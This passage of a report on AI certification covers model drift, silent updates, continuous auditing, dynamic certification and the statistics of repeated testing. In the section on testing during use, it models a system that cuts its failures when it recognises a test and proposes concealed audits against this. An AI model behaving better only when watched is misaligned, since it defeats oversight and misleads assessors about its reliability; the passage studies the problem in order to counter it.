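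| System | What it predicts | AUROC before deployment | AUROC after the first six months | Slope before deployment | Slope after the first six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| B | Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| C | A diagnosis, mainly from laboratory data | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| D | A bad outcome within 30 days, from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

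If a specification had required an AUROC of at least 0.80, all four systems would have passed before deployment, but only System C would have passed later. With a minimum of 0.75, all four would have passed both times. Whether drift makes a certificate misleading therefore depends on how far the system's score exceeded the minimum when it was certified.

Calibration worsened first. In the first six months System A's calibration slope fell to 0.88, while its AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81, so an assessor who checked only AUROC would have noticed little. Such a system still ranks patients almost as well as before, but it misjudges how likely each one is to deteriorate, so the wrong number of patients cross the threshold for action.

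The decline was associated with missing and late data, such as laboratory results that had not arrived when the system made its prediction. Changes in the patients' demographics had little or no association with it. These are correlations, and part of the gap may have other explanations. The tests before deployment may have overestimated performance, although this would not explain why all four systems kept getting worse after their first six months. Staff who act on a warning may also prevent the outcome, so that a correct prediction looks like a false alarm. Kopanitsa acknowledges that using a system can influence the outcomes researchers judge it by.

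Other medical systems have drifted faster. *Emerging algorithmic bias* describes a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% in the early months of the coronavirus pandemic, which led to its temporary shutdown. The paper is mainly about how drift can also affect fairness, because a model's accuracy may change differently for different groups of patients. A re-test that reports only average accuracy could miss these differences.

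It remains uncertain how common drift is. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues in which performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields. The paper calls decline a risk rather than a certainty, and warns against inferring that 91% of pathology tools will deteriorate. Kopanitsa's results come from a single organisation, and the study excluded systems that their developers frequently retrained, so the results show what can happen to models that are left alone.

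### Updates that outsiders cannot see

Retraining can counteract drift, but the assessor's evidence then comes from a model that is no longer in use. The new version is not necessarily better. Hatherley points out that adding training data can reduce accuracy, and that even training on the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model.

Suppose a doctor enters a patient's symptoms into a diagnostic program and accepts its answer. After an update, the program gives a different diagnosis for a second patient with the same symptoms and medical history. The doctor cannot assume that the newer answer is right, and has no way to find out why it changed. Hatherley calls this problem update opacity. *Update Opacity* distinguishes three ways it can arise. The developer may have kept no usable record of the change, the doctor may be unable to get the record in time, or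 the record may be too technical for the doctor to use.

An update that improves a model's results when it is tested alone can still lead to worse decisions for a while. Users learn from experience when to rely on a model and when to check its answers, and an update can make that experience misleading. Hatherley cites research in which the joint performance of people and a model dropped sharply after an update and recovered only as the users adjusted.

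Under the AI Act, a system can meet every requirement and keep its certificate while behaving differently from what its users have come to expect. A change normally counts as a substantial modification, and so requires a new assessment, if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance. But if a system keeps learning after its release, the provider can describe the expected changes in advance and have the original assessment cover them.

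People outside the company may not know that an update has happened. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell online access to AI models. Seven published numerical results from safety tests, but none let outsiders verify that customers were using the model the company had tested. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A company can also change how a system behaves without changing the model, for example by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every request.

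Abraham and Bucknall measured what companies disclose, so their results do not show that any company secretly replaced a model, only that such secrecy is avoidable. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so an assessor who notes the code can later check that the version is identical. Independent testing is a limited safeguard because six of the nine companies had terms of use that prohibit benchmarking or could discourage it.

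Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, spent more than four months monitoring 189 endpoints, the addresses through which other software uses providers' language models, for changes. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to the first piece of text in its reply. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers counted only large shifts in their averages. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the endpoints. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected models whose weights anyone can download, and none occurred at the 19 OpenAI endpoints they monitored.

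When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply, so the researchers had no confirmation. Their method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, or an improvement from a deterioration. A shift in the probabilities is a reason to test the system again, but it does not show that the system would fail. The method also works only where providers reveal the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this limitation by comparing the models' answers instead. Some hidden changes have been serious enough to become public. On three occasions in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. The explanations given at the time were rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third.

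### Systems used only inside a company

When a company sells a model, its customers complain if it suddenly behaves differently, so the company has a reason to release distinct versions and keep each one stable. The company doesn't have this pressure when only its own staff use the system, because there are no outside users to notice changes. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that a company can keep training such a system on its own code, connect it to new tools and other AI systems, and split it into several variants.

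In 2025 California and New York enacted laws that require large developers of the most advanced models to send the authorities a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks they see in using those models internally. Between summaries, the developer decides which changes to a model are substantial enough to disclose. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January and then trains it further every day in February. By March the system may be able to do much more than in January, although the company considered each change too small to report. The European code of practice for general-purpose models has a similar weakness, since it calls for a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially but relies on the provider to judge when that has happened.

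Small changes can add up quickly. Suppose a company must disclose any single change that raises a system's failure rate by more than 10%. Twenty successive increases of 5% would multiply the rate by 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7, without requiring any disclosure. Comparing each version with the last one assessed, instead of with the previous day's, would reveal the increase. Kwon and Casper base their argument on the texts of laws and proposals, and their example is hypothetical. Outsiders can't easily measure how quickly internal systems change in practice, for the reasons they give.

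### Whether the requirements have to change too

Drift and updates show that a single test is not enough. An argument for changing the standard would need cases where people came to want something different from the system, and that did not happen in any of these. Testing again against the same requirement would have revealed the declines at Instacart and in the four hospital systems. Instacart's engineers noticed theirs because they measured accuracy the same way before and after March 2020.

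Drift can still lead people to edit a specification. If the customer-service program's specification states that 10% of requests are hard, someone has to change the figure to 30%. This corrects a description of the users but doesn't change the 1% limit. A hospital whose specification mentions only AUROC might add a requirement for calibration after seeing results like Kopanitsa's. This would fill a gap in the specification, as a clause about a newly discovered attack does.

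A harder case arises when no available system can meet the old requirement. Suppose Instacart had required 90% accuracy. Its retrained model reached only about 85%, so the company would have had to lower the requirement or do without the predictions. Drift would have prompted this decision about what is acceptable, but could not have settled it alone. A sepsis model that fell equally far short might have to be switched off, because people care more about its mistakes than about the nuisance of a wrong prediction about eggs. They could have known that before either model got worse.

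Brecker and colleagues mention in passing that societies come to reject grounds for decisions that once seemed normal. That would be a reason to revise a requirement, but they do not describe a case in which it affected an assessed system. They also observe that cultural change can alter how customers talk to a system, including the words they choose. This is drift again, even though changing values caused it, because a chatbot that misinterprets its users when their vocabulary changes is failing a requirement it used to meet.

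## Testing repeatedly against an unchanged standard

When a system's performance drifts but people still want the same thing from it, the obvious remedy is to test it again. This requires deciding when to test, which changes the developer may make between tests, and what happens if the system fails. Standards bodies, researchers and regulators have developed several approaches. Usually only the system, its permitted uses or its certificate changes, although many of the approaches have names such as "continuous" or "dynamic" that can suggest the standard changes too.

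### Continuous auditing

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) is one of three bodies that the EU recognises as makers of European standards. Its *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (January 2026) explains how a provider can turn its obligations into measurements that software repeats, so that an AI system is audited automatically while it is in use.

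The provider first collects the laws, standards, industry guidelines and company policies that apply to the system and merges them into one document. If two of them conflict, law overrides harmonised standards, which override industry practice and internal policy. The provider then chooses the aspects of quality that matter, such as accuracy or avoiding bias, and lists the risks under each. For each risk it decides to reduce rather than accept, it writes a measurable requirement with a metric, a measurement method and a frequency.

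One of ETSI's examples is an assistant that summarises customers' support tickets and drafts replies. It might copy names, email addresses or phone numbers into its summaries or logs, which could break data-protection law. The provider could measure the share of summaries that contain such details and set a limit on it.

The result is a file that people can read and software can run. Stakeholders approve it once, and again only after a significant change to the system, its data or its obligations. After that, a new round of testing starts after a planned event, such as a scheduled review or the release of a new model, or a warning, such as a shift in the data, a fall in performance or a security problem. In each round, software gathers logs and test results, compares them with the thresholds in the file and reports the outcome. If the system misses a threshold, it loses its conformity status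 or has it adjusted.

A company can use the method to assess itself or give the results to an outside auditor. A certification body can also connect its own software to the stream of evidence and renew or revoke a certificate automatically. ETSI calls this a "living certificate". The model, the data and the certificate's status can change from one round to the next, but the thresholds stay the same until someone revises them.

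This would help with drift caused by customers sending harder requests, because the software measures performance on current requests instead of the original test cases. But it can only count failures it can detect. It can search a summary for a phone number within seconds, whereas a wrong diagnosis may take months to discover.

The provider also takes the lead in choosing the thresholds and must justify them by the system's intended use and risks. An outside auditor, if there is one, checks or accepts them. Hourly testing is of little use if the threshold is too lenient. The AI Act does not require this method, although ETSI expects future harmonised standards to require something similar. ETSI (2026) announced the document as a way to meet the Act's existing duty to monitor systems after sale.

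### Permission that widens with evidence

Continuous auditing takes the system's intended use as given, whereas dynamic certification expands or narrows the range of permitted uses as evidence comes in. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) defines it as repeatedly revising which pairs of use and context are permitted. Delivering parcels by drone in a suburb is one such pair, and doing so in a city centre is another. The paper compares this to the way the United States approves drugs, first for limited uses under close supervision and later for broader ones.

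*Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024) follows an imagined delivery robot through the process. Its designers begin with a formal model, which precisely describes the robot and how it should behave in various situations. Writing this down reveals conflicts early. For example, the robot should be fast enough to deliver on time but should not speed through a crowd.

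The designers then test simulated robots in virtual streets. At this stage they can still cheaply change the robot's design, the formal model and the list of what different groups need from the robot. Once the simulations suggest that the robot will probably behave as required, it moves to a controlled physical setting, such as a purpose-built street or a secluded part of a city. There the testers create situations in which they expect it to fail, to find the limits of its abilities.

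Finally, the robot makes deliveries in ordinary streets under close monitoring. If it performs well, the overseers may allow it into busier areas or reduce human supervision. If its performance gets worse or a new risk appears, they can restrict or withdraw the permission. The designers may also return to the simulator after a surprise in the street.

The earlier paper's drone example shows how a calculation can help set the boundary. The drone delivers parcels in an area where a ground robot also works. Whenever the drone loses its wireless connection, it has to land on the spot, possibly on the robot. The requirement is that it reach its destination without ever landing on the robot. Let *p*₁ be the probability that it loses the connection and *p*₂ the probability that it regains it. Bakirtzis and colleagues first assume that the two are equal, and calculate that the drone's best strategy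 then succeeds at least about 93% of the time.

If test flights show that the two probabilities differ, the designers have to recalculate. A regulator could then permit flights only where *p*₁ is at most 0.15. The drone might qualify in a suburb but not in a city, where concrete buildings block the signal. To fly there, the company could fit a better radio, put up signal towers or have the drone land only on roofs, where it cannot hit the robot. The requirement is the same everywhere, but whether the drone may fly depends on the place and the equipment.

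The calculation covers a small grid of imaginary streets, and neither paper reports a trial with a real regulator. Bakirtzis and colleagues acknowledge that the approach needs much better simulations and ways of measuring uncertainty. They warn that without these improvements, the approach could become a checklist that repeats the current practice of deploying a system and watching what happens.

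### Changes approved in advance

A regulator can also approve a plan for future changes along with the product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that contain AI. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025 version) recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The agency reviews the plan when the manufacturer applies to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again.

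Suppose the company behind the tumour-finding program expects hospitals to buy new scanners. Its plan might include retraining the program on images from those scanners and describe how staff will collect and label the images. The plan might also allow a release only if the new version stays within the original limits on missed tumours and false alarms when tested on a fresh sample. A version that passes can go straight to hospitals.

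If the company also wanted the program to recommend treatments, this plan would not help, because it doesn't cover treatments. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance explains when a change still needs a new submission. The company also could not relax the limits on its own, because they are part of what the agency approved. The plan lets the company change the model, but the criteria for accepting a new version stay fixed.

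Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act has a similar purpose. It requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", as defined earlier, even if the same customer continues to use the system. The exception for systems that keep learning covers only changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation.

The American and European rules differ in who reviews the plan. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale. Under the AI Act, a company that sells recruitment software assesses its own system, so it also decides whether its list of future changes is acceptable. A vague entry such as "improvements from user feedback" could cover almost any change, and no outside body has to check it beforehand.

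Advance approval also depends on the provider knowing what has changed. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for agents, which plan their own steps, use other software and adjust to the results. An agent's behaviour can shift gradually during use and may eventually go beyond what the first assessment anticipated. The paper concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour drifts. This is a legal argument, not a court ruling, and the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents when the paper was written in April 2026. Even so, a list of permitted changes is of little use to a provider that cannot compare it with what the agent now does.

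### The errors that repetition adds

Each new test is another chance for a bad system to pass by luck. In the earlier test of 299 cases without a failure, a system that fails exactly 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing. Suppose its developer makes a small update after every refusal and applies again, up to 20 times, and that none of the updates makes the system any better. The probability that it passes at least once is

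1 − (1 − 0.0495)²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

An assessor who knew that the updates had made no difference could combine the results. Twenty full tests would give 5,980 cases and about 60 failures, and nobody would certify the system on that record. But the assessor usually can't know whether the updates made a difference. If each version counts as a new system, the evidence excludes the failures of earlier versions.

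Repeated testing can also hurt good systems. If an assessor withdraws a certificate after one failed re-test, a system that fails 0.2% of the time, a fifth of the limit, would have only about 6 chances in a million of passing all 20 tests. Even a system that fails 0.01% of the time would have an almost 50% chance of losing its certificate. A weekly automated audit would reach 20 tests in under five months.

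An assessor can keep bad systems out by halving the permitted error at each attempt. The chance of wrongly certifying a system at the limit is then 2.5% on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, and so on. These chances never add up to more than 5%, however often the developer applies, but the tests soon become very demanding. The table shows how demanding they become if the assessor continues to require a test without failures.

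| Attempt | Permitted chance of passing a system at the 1% limit | Cases needed without a failure | Chance that a system failing 0.2% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 368 | 48% |
| 5th | 0.16% | 643 | 28% |
| 10th | 0.005% | 988 | 14% |
| 20th | 0.000005% | 1,678 | 3% |

Larger tests that tolerate a few failures would be kinder to good systems, but they cost more.

deVadoss considers an alternative called alpha-investing, which the statisticians Foster and Stine published in 2008. The assessor starts with a budget of permitted error and spends part of it on every test. A refusal reduces the budget and a certification adds to it. For example, an assessor with a budget of 0.04 might use a test that a system at the limit has a 2% chance of passing. A refusal costs 0.02/0.98, or about 0.02, which leaves half the budget. A certification adds 0.05 and brings the budget to 0.09.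 The assessor may never risk more than the budget can cover, so a run of refusals forces the next tests to be stricter.

If the assessor sets the method at 5%, it guarantees that

expected false certificates ≤ 5% × (expected certificates + 0.95).

If every system a developer submits is over the limit, all its certificates are false, and the formula limits their expected number to at most 0.05, no matter how many times the developer applies. By comparison, repeating the 299-case test 20 times on systems at the limit would produce about one false certificate. But the formula's limit rises with the number of certificates, so an assessor who expects to issue 100 could expect about five to be false. Alpha-investing therefore limits the share of certificates that are false, but the chance that at least one is false may still be high.

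DeVadoss compared these rules in a simulation of 24 successive applications, repeated 5,000 times. Each test had 400 cases, and the limit was a 5% failure rate. On average, 70% of the systems were good, with a 2% failure rate, and the rest were exactly at the limit.

| Rule | Good systems certified | Sequences with at least one false certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the permitted error each time | 21% | 1% |
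| Repeat the same test | 94% | 23% |
| Alpha-investing | 92% | 34% |

With halving, hardly any good systems passed after the fifteenth application. Alpha-investing did slightly worse than repeating the same test on both measures, probably because most of the systems were good, so certifications kept refilling the budget and the assessor could use lenient tests. The case for alpha-investing is that its guarantee also holds when most applicants are bad, which this simulation did not test. When deVadoss made the bad systems fail 8% of the time instead of 5%, false certificates almost disappeared under all three rules.

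The choice of rule depends on how much harm a false certificate can do. For a heart monitor, even one false certificate might be too many, so an assessor might prefer halving or a cap on the number of attempts. For software that sorts customer complaints, a small share of false certificates could be tolerable. A company could evade any of these rules by presenting one system as several, each with a fresh budget. DeVadoss therefore proposes a single budget for the whole company, which it could divide among its systems as it likes.

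### Noticing failures and paying for new tests

Re-testing after a warning works only if the warning arrives. DeVadoss also simulated a monitor checking streams of 2,000 cases in which the system's failure rate starts at 2% and jumps halfway through. When the rate rose to 20%, the monitor always raised an alarm, after 55 further cases on average. When it rose to 8%, the monitor raised an alarm in only 45% of the streams, with an average delay of 490 cases, even though it received immediate confirmation of whether each case was a failure.

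Monitors of real systems rarely have such good information. NIST AI 800-4 (2026), the American standards agency's report on monitoring deployed AI systems, points to a lack of validated methods. This is a particular problem for event-based triggers. If nobody has validated the monitor, the absence of an alert may mean that the system is working well or that the monitor cannot detect the fault. Scheduled tests are a partial safeguard, since they run whether or not anyone has noticed a problem.

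Testing during use has one advantage over laboratory testing because the assessor can make it hard for the system to recognise a test. In deVadoss's proposal, the assessor randomly chooses in advance which future cases to check and publishes an encrypted record of the choice. The assessor reveals the choice only after the system has handled the cases, so the system cannot behave better only on those cases. In one calculation, the permitted failure rate was 5% and the system's actual rate was 6%, but it cut its failures by 60% whenever it recognised a test. If it recognised every test case in an ordinary audit, it passed 74% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the concealed audit. The method needs an independent person who can judge afterwards whether each answer was a failure.

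Handing the system's work to people after an alarm may reduce mistakes but make the work slower. A regulator that counts only the system's failures will always see the handover as an improvement. Suppose the system now fails 20% of the time and people fail 1% of the time. By deVadoss's calculation, the handover is worthwhile only if the extra cost of a human decision is less than 19% of the cost of a failure.

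Certification also needs enough qualified assessors. The EU ran short of them after its Medical Device Regulation began to apply in May 2021. Manufacturers of devices approved under the older rules originally had until May 2024 to get new certificates. In its 2023 proposal to extend the deadline, the European Commission reported that notified bodies, the organizations that assess devices, had received 8,120 applications by October 2022 and had issued 1,990 certificates. The EU then gave manufacturers that met certain conditions until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk.

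This backlog arose because the EU had changed the requirements, so a great many devices needed new certificates at about the same time. Although it is often cited as a warning against frequent re-certification, it is better evidence of the burden of revising a standard than of re-testing against an old one. Still, both kinds of work need the same assessors, and re-testing every AI system after each update would quickly take up their time.

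ETSI proposes automation to reduce the burden of repeated testing. Another approach is to repeat only the tests whose results a change has made out of date. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes giving each piece of evidence an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. For example, suppose testers of an AI agent that issues refunds have shown that a separate program on the server blocks refunds over a set amount, whatever the model writes. That evidence remains valid when the developer retrains the model, but evidence about how often the model misreads a request does not. Under deVadoss's definition of conformance, by contrast, any change to the configuration ends the whole claim.

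Srivastava's approach would save many tests, but it relies on a complete list of dependencies. If the new model can call a tool that bypasses the server's check, and nobody has recorded this, the old evidence will wrongly still count as valid. Srivastava describes the scheme as a proposal and has not tested whether it improves decisions.

### Which schemes can change a requirement

Most of these schemes re-test a system against the same requirement. FDA's change plans and Article 43(4) are meant to let a product change without anyone having to reconsider what it should do. The statistical rules control how often an assessor wrongly decides that a system meets a preset limit.

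ETSI's method is more flexible because it allows a company to redefine the scope and metrics of an audit when technology or regulation changes, and treats updating the requirements as part of the process. But the new requirements come from elsewhere, such as a legislature, a standards body or a customer. The method includes a process for incorporating them but doesn't provide a way to decide that an old requirement has become wrong.

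A continuous audit also covers only requirements that someone can turn into metrics. Suppose people come to believe that recruitment software should treat rejected applicants with more respect. The audit could not include this until somebody found a way to measure it, perhaps by checking whether each applicant receives an explanation. That measure might capture only a small part of what people wanted.

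Dynamic certification goes further by letting the people who run it revise what counts as success. Bakirtzis and colleagues start from a description of the system's components, the contexts in which it should work, what counts as success in each context, and the variations in its surroundings that it should withstand. The people running the process can revise any part of this description at any stage. In the final stage, testers look for ordinary faults and for mismatches between the values the system puts into practice and those its users expect. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) likewise lists modified requirements among the results of dynamic certification.

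Suppose the delivery robot never hits anyone but regularly passes within a few centimetres of pedestrians. It meets a requirement to avoid collisions, but residents still find it intolerable. Under dynamic certification, their complaint can lead to a new requirement that the robot keep its distance. This revises the standard itself, because the robot could fail the new specification without having changed. Bakirtzis and colleagues want the people affected to help set such requirements before, during and after the system's design.

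The same freedom makes the results harder to interpret. If the overseers allow the robot into a busier district, it may have become safer, or they may have relaxed their definition of success. Bakirtzis and colleagues propose using the formal models as "living documents" that record each change and the reasons for it. An outsider could then tell which had happened, as long as the overseers kept the record honestly.

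A mismatch between a system and its users also does not necessarily mean that anyone's values have changed. If anyone had asked the residents ten years earlier, they would probably have objected to a robot brushing past them. If so, the new requirement corrects the designers' misunderstanding of a standard that had not changed. To detect a change in values, the overseers would have to ask similar questions again years later.

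The proposal makes this less likely, because it allows the overseers to reduce their monitoring as they learn how the system behaves. Reducing it is sensible when the aim is to find faults, which become rarer as a design matures, but values may change long after the robot has become familiar and the overseers have stopped asking people about it. The 2024 chapter acknowledges that keeping the framework in line with changing social values is difficult, but does not say how often to consult people or whose view should prevail when they disagree.

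## How social values change, and the argument for changing the standard with them

A complaint like the residents' about the delivery robot may reflect new values, or old ones that the designers overlooked. Anyone who wants to revise a standard because society has changed needs to tell these two cases apart and to know how often values change.

Much of the research on this comes from Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology. In *Design for value change* (2018), he pointed out that people who design technology around particular values had paid little attention to how those values may change once the technology is in use, and he proposed a taxonomy of the changes. *Value Change and Technological Design* (van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023), which van de Poel co-wrote, describes five types of change. The table gives one of the article's examples for each type,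 and the last column adds an imagined parallel for the hospital's tumour-finding program.

| Type of change | Example | Parallel for the tumour-finding program |
|---|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability, in the design of energy systems | Patients begin to expect an explanation of each result |
| An existing value becomes relevant to a technology | Health, after studies linked the noise of wind turbines to health problems | Doctors' own skills become a concern, because relying on the program may weaken them |
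| Priorities change | Car designers came to give more weight to the safety of pedestrians and cyclists | Patients accept more false alarms to avoid a missed tumour |
| The meaning of a value changes | Privacy came to mean control over information more than a room of one's own | Fairness comes to mean equal detection rates, where it once meant using the same program for everyone |
| The specification of a value changes | The EU outlawed battery cages for hens | The required detection rate rises from 90 to 93 in every 100 |

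A specification can change while values stay the same. Van der Weij and colleagues acknowledge that the ban on battery cages does not have to mean that anyone's views on animal welfare changed.

The list has no entry for values that people give up. More than fifty years ago, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher included both the acquisition and the abandonment of values in his account of value change, which Nickel (2025) recalls in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*. A standard that followed society's values would sometimes have to drop a requirement.

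Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, follow the philosopher John Dewey in treating values as tools that people use to recognise and deal with moral problems. People bring their existing values to a new situation. If those values do not help, people may work out a new answer, and if the same problem keeps coming up elsewhere, that answer can become a value that much of society shares. Sustainability is the standard example of a new value. The term dates from 1713, when it referred to replenishing German forests. Sustainability became a global concern in the twentieth century, as pesticides, industrial growth and nuclear accidents raised similar problems in many places. It became prominent in moral debate after an international commission's report on sustainable development in 1987.

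In AI the usual example is explainability, the demand that people be able to find out why a system reached its result. Van de Poel's *Understanding technology-induced value change* (2022), a summary of this theory for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, calls it a "(somewhat) new value" that people articulated because machine learning is opaque. "Somewhat" is apt, because a loan applicant could always ask a bank officer for reasons, and an engineer could read the rules in an older lending program. People may have cared about reasons all along and needed no separate requirement until developers began to use models that nobody could read. But an opaque model would meet a specification from that earlier period, so somebody has to revise the specification whether explainability is a new value or an old one applied to a new problem.

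### Describing a change and judging it

A historian can explain why a society's values changed without saying whether they improved. *Understanding value change* (Van de Poel, 2022) separates these two tasks, using the example of the contraceptive pill, which reached the Netherlands around 1963. Earlier contraceptives often failed, and Dutch doctors had been reluctant to prescribe them because they did not want to add to the number of abortions. The pill was reliable, and women could take it for reasons unconnected with casual sex, which made it less of a taboo. By 1976, 40% of Dutch women used it. Private views about sex had begun to shift before the pill arrived, and the pill helped these new views replace the official morality.

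Someone who accepts all of this can still reach any of the four verdicts that van de Poel distinguishes: moral progress, moral regress, neutral change or uncertainty. Uncertainty may be warranted for a new technology, because people lack the experience they would need to judge it. Van de Poel also doubts that the pill changed what is morally acceptable, though it helped to change what people believed was acceptable.

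The Dutch case also shows that private values can differ from what a society seems to expect. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whom van de Poel cites, describes norms that people privately reject but follow because each believes the others approve. For instance, surveys find low support for female genital cutting in Sudan and several other countries where it is widespread. If attitudes to an AI system work the same way, complaints could appear suddenly after years of private discontent, and a standards body that waited for them would act late.

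### New values and new facts

Van der Weij and colleagues count new information as one of the ways values change, but wind turbines show why this is questionable. People valued their health before anyone built a turbine, and they learned only that turbines could affect it. A rough test is whether people would have objected earlier if they had known the facts. If so, their knowledge has changed and the specification had a gap. If they would not have objected then but do now, their values have changed.

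Some cases fall in between. In 2013 Google introduced Glass, glasses with a built-in camera and an Internet connection, and assured wearers that they would control their own data. But the people around them felt uneasy on dates, in locker rooms and at the dinner table, even when the device was not recording. They began to think they could lose privacy in a shared room even if no information left it. The test doesn't clearly show whether they discovered what they had always valued or came to value something new, because nobody could have told them beforehand how being around the device would feel.

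Public concern about minors' use of companion chatbots, programs designed to converse like a friend or romantic partner, seems to draw on both new facts and new values. Suppose an early specification requires such a chatbot to avoid sexual content and to refuse to give instructions for self-harm. If evidence then emerges that long conversations leave some lonely teenagers more isolated, parents have learned of a harm they never wanted a product to do to their children. The specification then needs another clause and a test for it.

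Other objections do not depend on such evidence. A parent may believe that no company should sell a child an imitation of friendship, even one that leaves the child cheerful and safe. If few people thought so when the products appeared and many think so later, society has changed its view of what protecting children requires. The type of objection affects what the new specification should say. A developer could address the concern about isolation with a safer chatbot, but no improvement would satisfy someone who objects to the imitation itself and wants minors kept off the product. A survey that asked only whether chatbots worried people could not show which concern had grown.

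### How quickly values change

In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 papers, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) distinguish three speeds at which values change. The values that matter can differ from one decision to the next, as when a care robot leaves a patient and speaks to a relative in another room. Users may change their goals during a system's lifetime, as when someone who first wanted entertainment from social media later wants to spend less time on it. They write that a society's values change over "years, decades, or even centuries".

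That range is too wide for a standards body to use in deciding how often to meet. It is also an estimate rather than a measurement. The only example McKinlay and colleagues give is duelling, which was once a proper response to an insult and is now illegal in many countries. The care robot is hardly a case of changing values, since a fixed specification can include rules for how to treat patients and how to treat relatives.

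Theories of culture suggest that social values take decades to change. According to van de Poel, the social psychologist Geert Hofstede thought that cultural values need 50 to 100 years to change unless something extreme happens. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart held that people form their values before adulthood and change them little afterwards, so a society's values change mainly as one generation replaces another.

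Public opinion can change even when few individuals change their minds. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* reports that in 1972, 42% of Americans wanted public libraries to ban communist books, including 55% of those aged 45 and over and 25% of those aged 26 and under. Forty-seven years later, about a quarter of all Americans wanted a ban, yet opinion within each birth cohort was almost the same as in 1972. The total had fallen because older people had died and younger people with different views had taken their place. It fell by about 17 percentage points, an average of less than 2 points every five years, which is how long a certificate under the AI Act can last. Gay marriage is an exception, because individuals did change their minds about it.

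Dutch data show somewhat more change in individuals' values over their lives. VU Amsterdam's *What we find important changes over time* (2025) describes a study that followed 1,599 people for twelve years. Safety became more important to every generation, while the importance of conformity and achievement remained stable. Millennials' values changed more than those of older people.

Values also change differently from country to country. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) used the World Values Survey to trace the values of 40 countries from about 1999 to 2023. They placed each country on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Ten countries, including Germany and Brazil, moved fairly steadily in one direction. Six, including India and Japan, turned back sharply.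 Four barely moved, and they could not establish the shape of the path for the remaining twenty from the surveys.

All these surveys cover matters such as religion, authority and security, but not what people require of AI. Surveys by the Pew Research Center come closer. The share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since, including in the latest survey, of 3,488 people in June 2026. Nearly all the change came in about a year, soon after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Many respondents may have been judging an unfamiliar technology by the values they already had, and a developer cannot tell from a feeling of concern what to do differently.

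Demands about a particular technology probably develop faster than general values but more slowly than such feelings. Van de Poel and Kudina estimate that Europeans had used the Internet for about 20 years before discomfort with permanent online records led to a legal right to be forgotten in 2014. They concede that the idea was older, since a 1974 British law already allowed people to leave some criminal convictions behind. Values can also change quickly. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, health and safety gained importance relative to privacy, democracy and economic welfare, but this shift later partly reversed.

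### The argument in four steps

The argument for revising the standard can be set out like this:

1. An AI system is trustworthy only if it meets the legitimate expectations of the people it affects.
2. Those expectations change over time.
3. Nobody can write a specification that anticipates all the changes.
4. Therefore, if a specification is to keep identifying trustworthy systems, people must revise it.

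The first premise resembles the ISO and IEC definition of trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations, but adds the word "legitimate". Without that word the premise would be false, because an employer might expect recruitment software to quietly favour men, and software that did not do so would be no less trustworthy.

The same word, "expectations," makes the second premise harder to establish. Surveys show that what people expect changes over time, but they do not show that what people are entitled to expect changes too. If "expectations" means legitimate expectations in the first premise and actual ones in the second, the conclusion does not follow.

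Van de Poel offers a way to close this gap. If values are beliefs about what is good, new information or experience can justify changing them, as with any other belief. The second premise then becomes the claim that people's justified beliefs about what they may expect from AI change as they live with it. This claim is plausible, but it narrows the argument. The changes that are easiest to justify this way come from learning facts, such as the effects of turbine noise, and a defender of the fixed specification already accepts corrections for new facts. The argument adds something only where experience shows people what a value requires, as it may have done with Google Glass, or gives them good reason to rank their values differently.

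The third premise is true if it means that nobody can foresee every change. Six of the countries that Daryani and colleagues studied reversed course, so extending the earlier trend would have given the wrong prediction for them. But people can foresee some changes. *Future value change* suggests ways to identify realistic possibilities for future values, and van der Weij and colleagues recommend writing scenarios of the moral controversies that a technology may cause.

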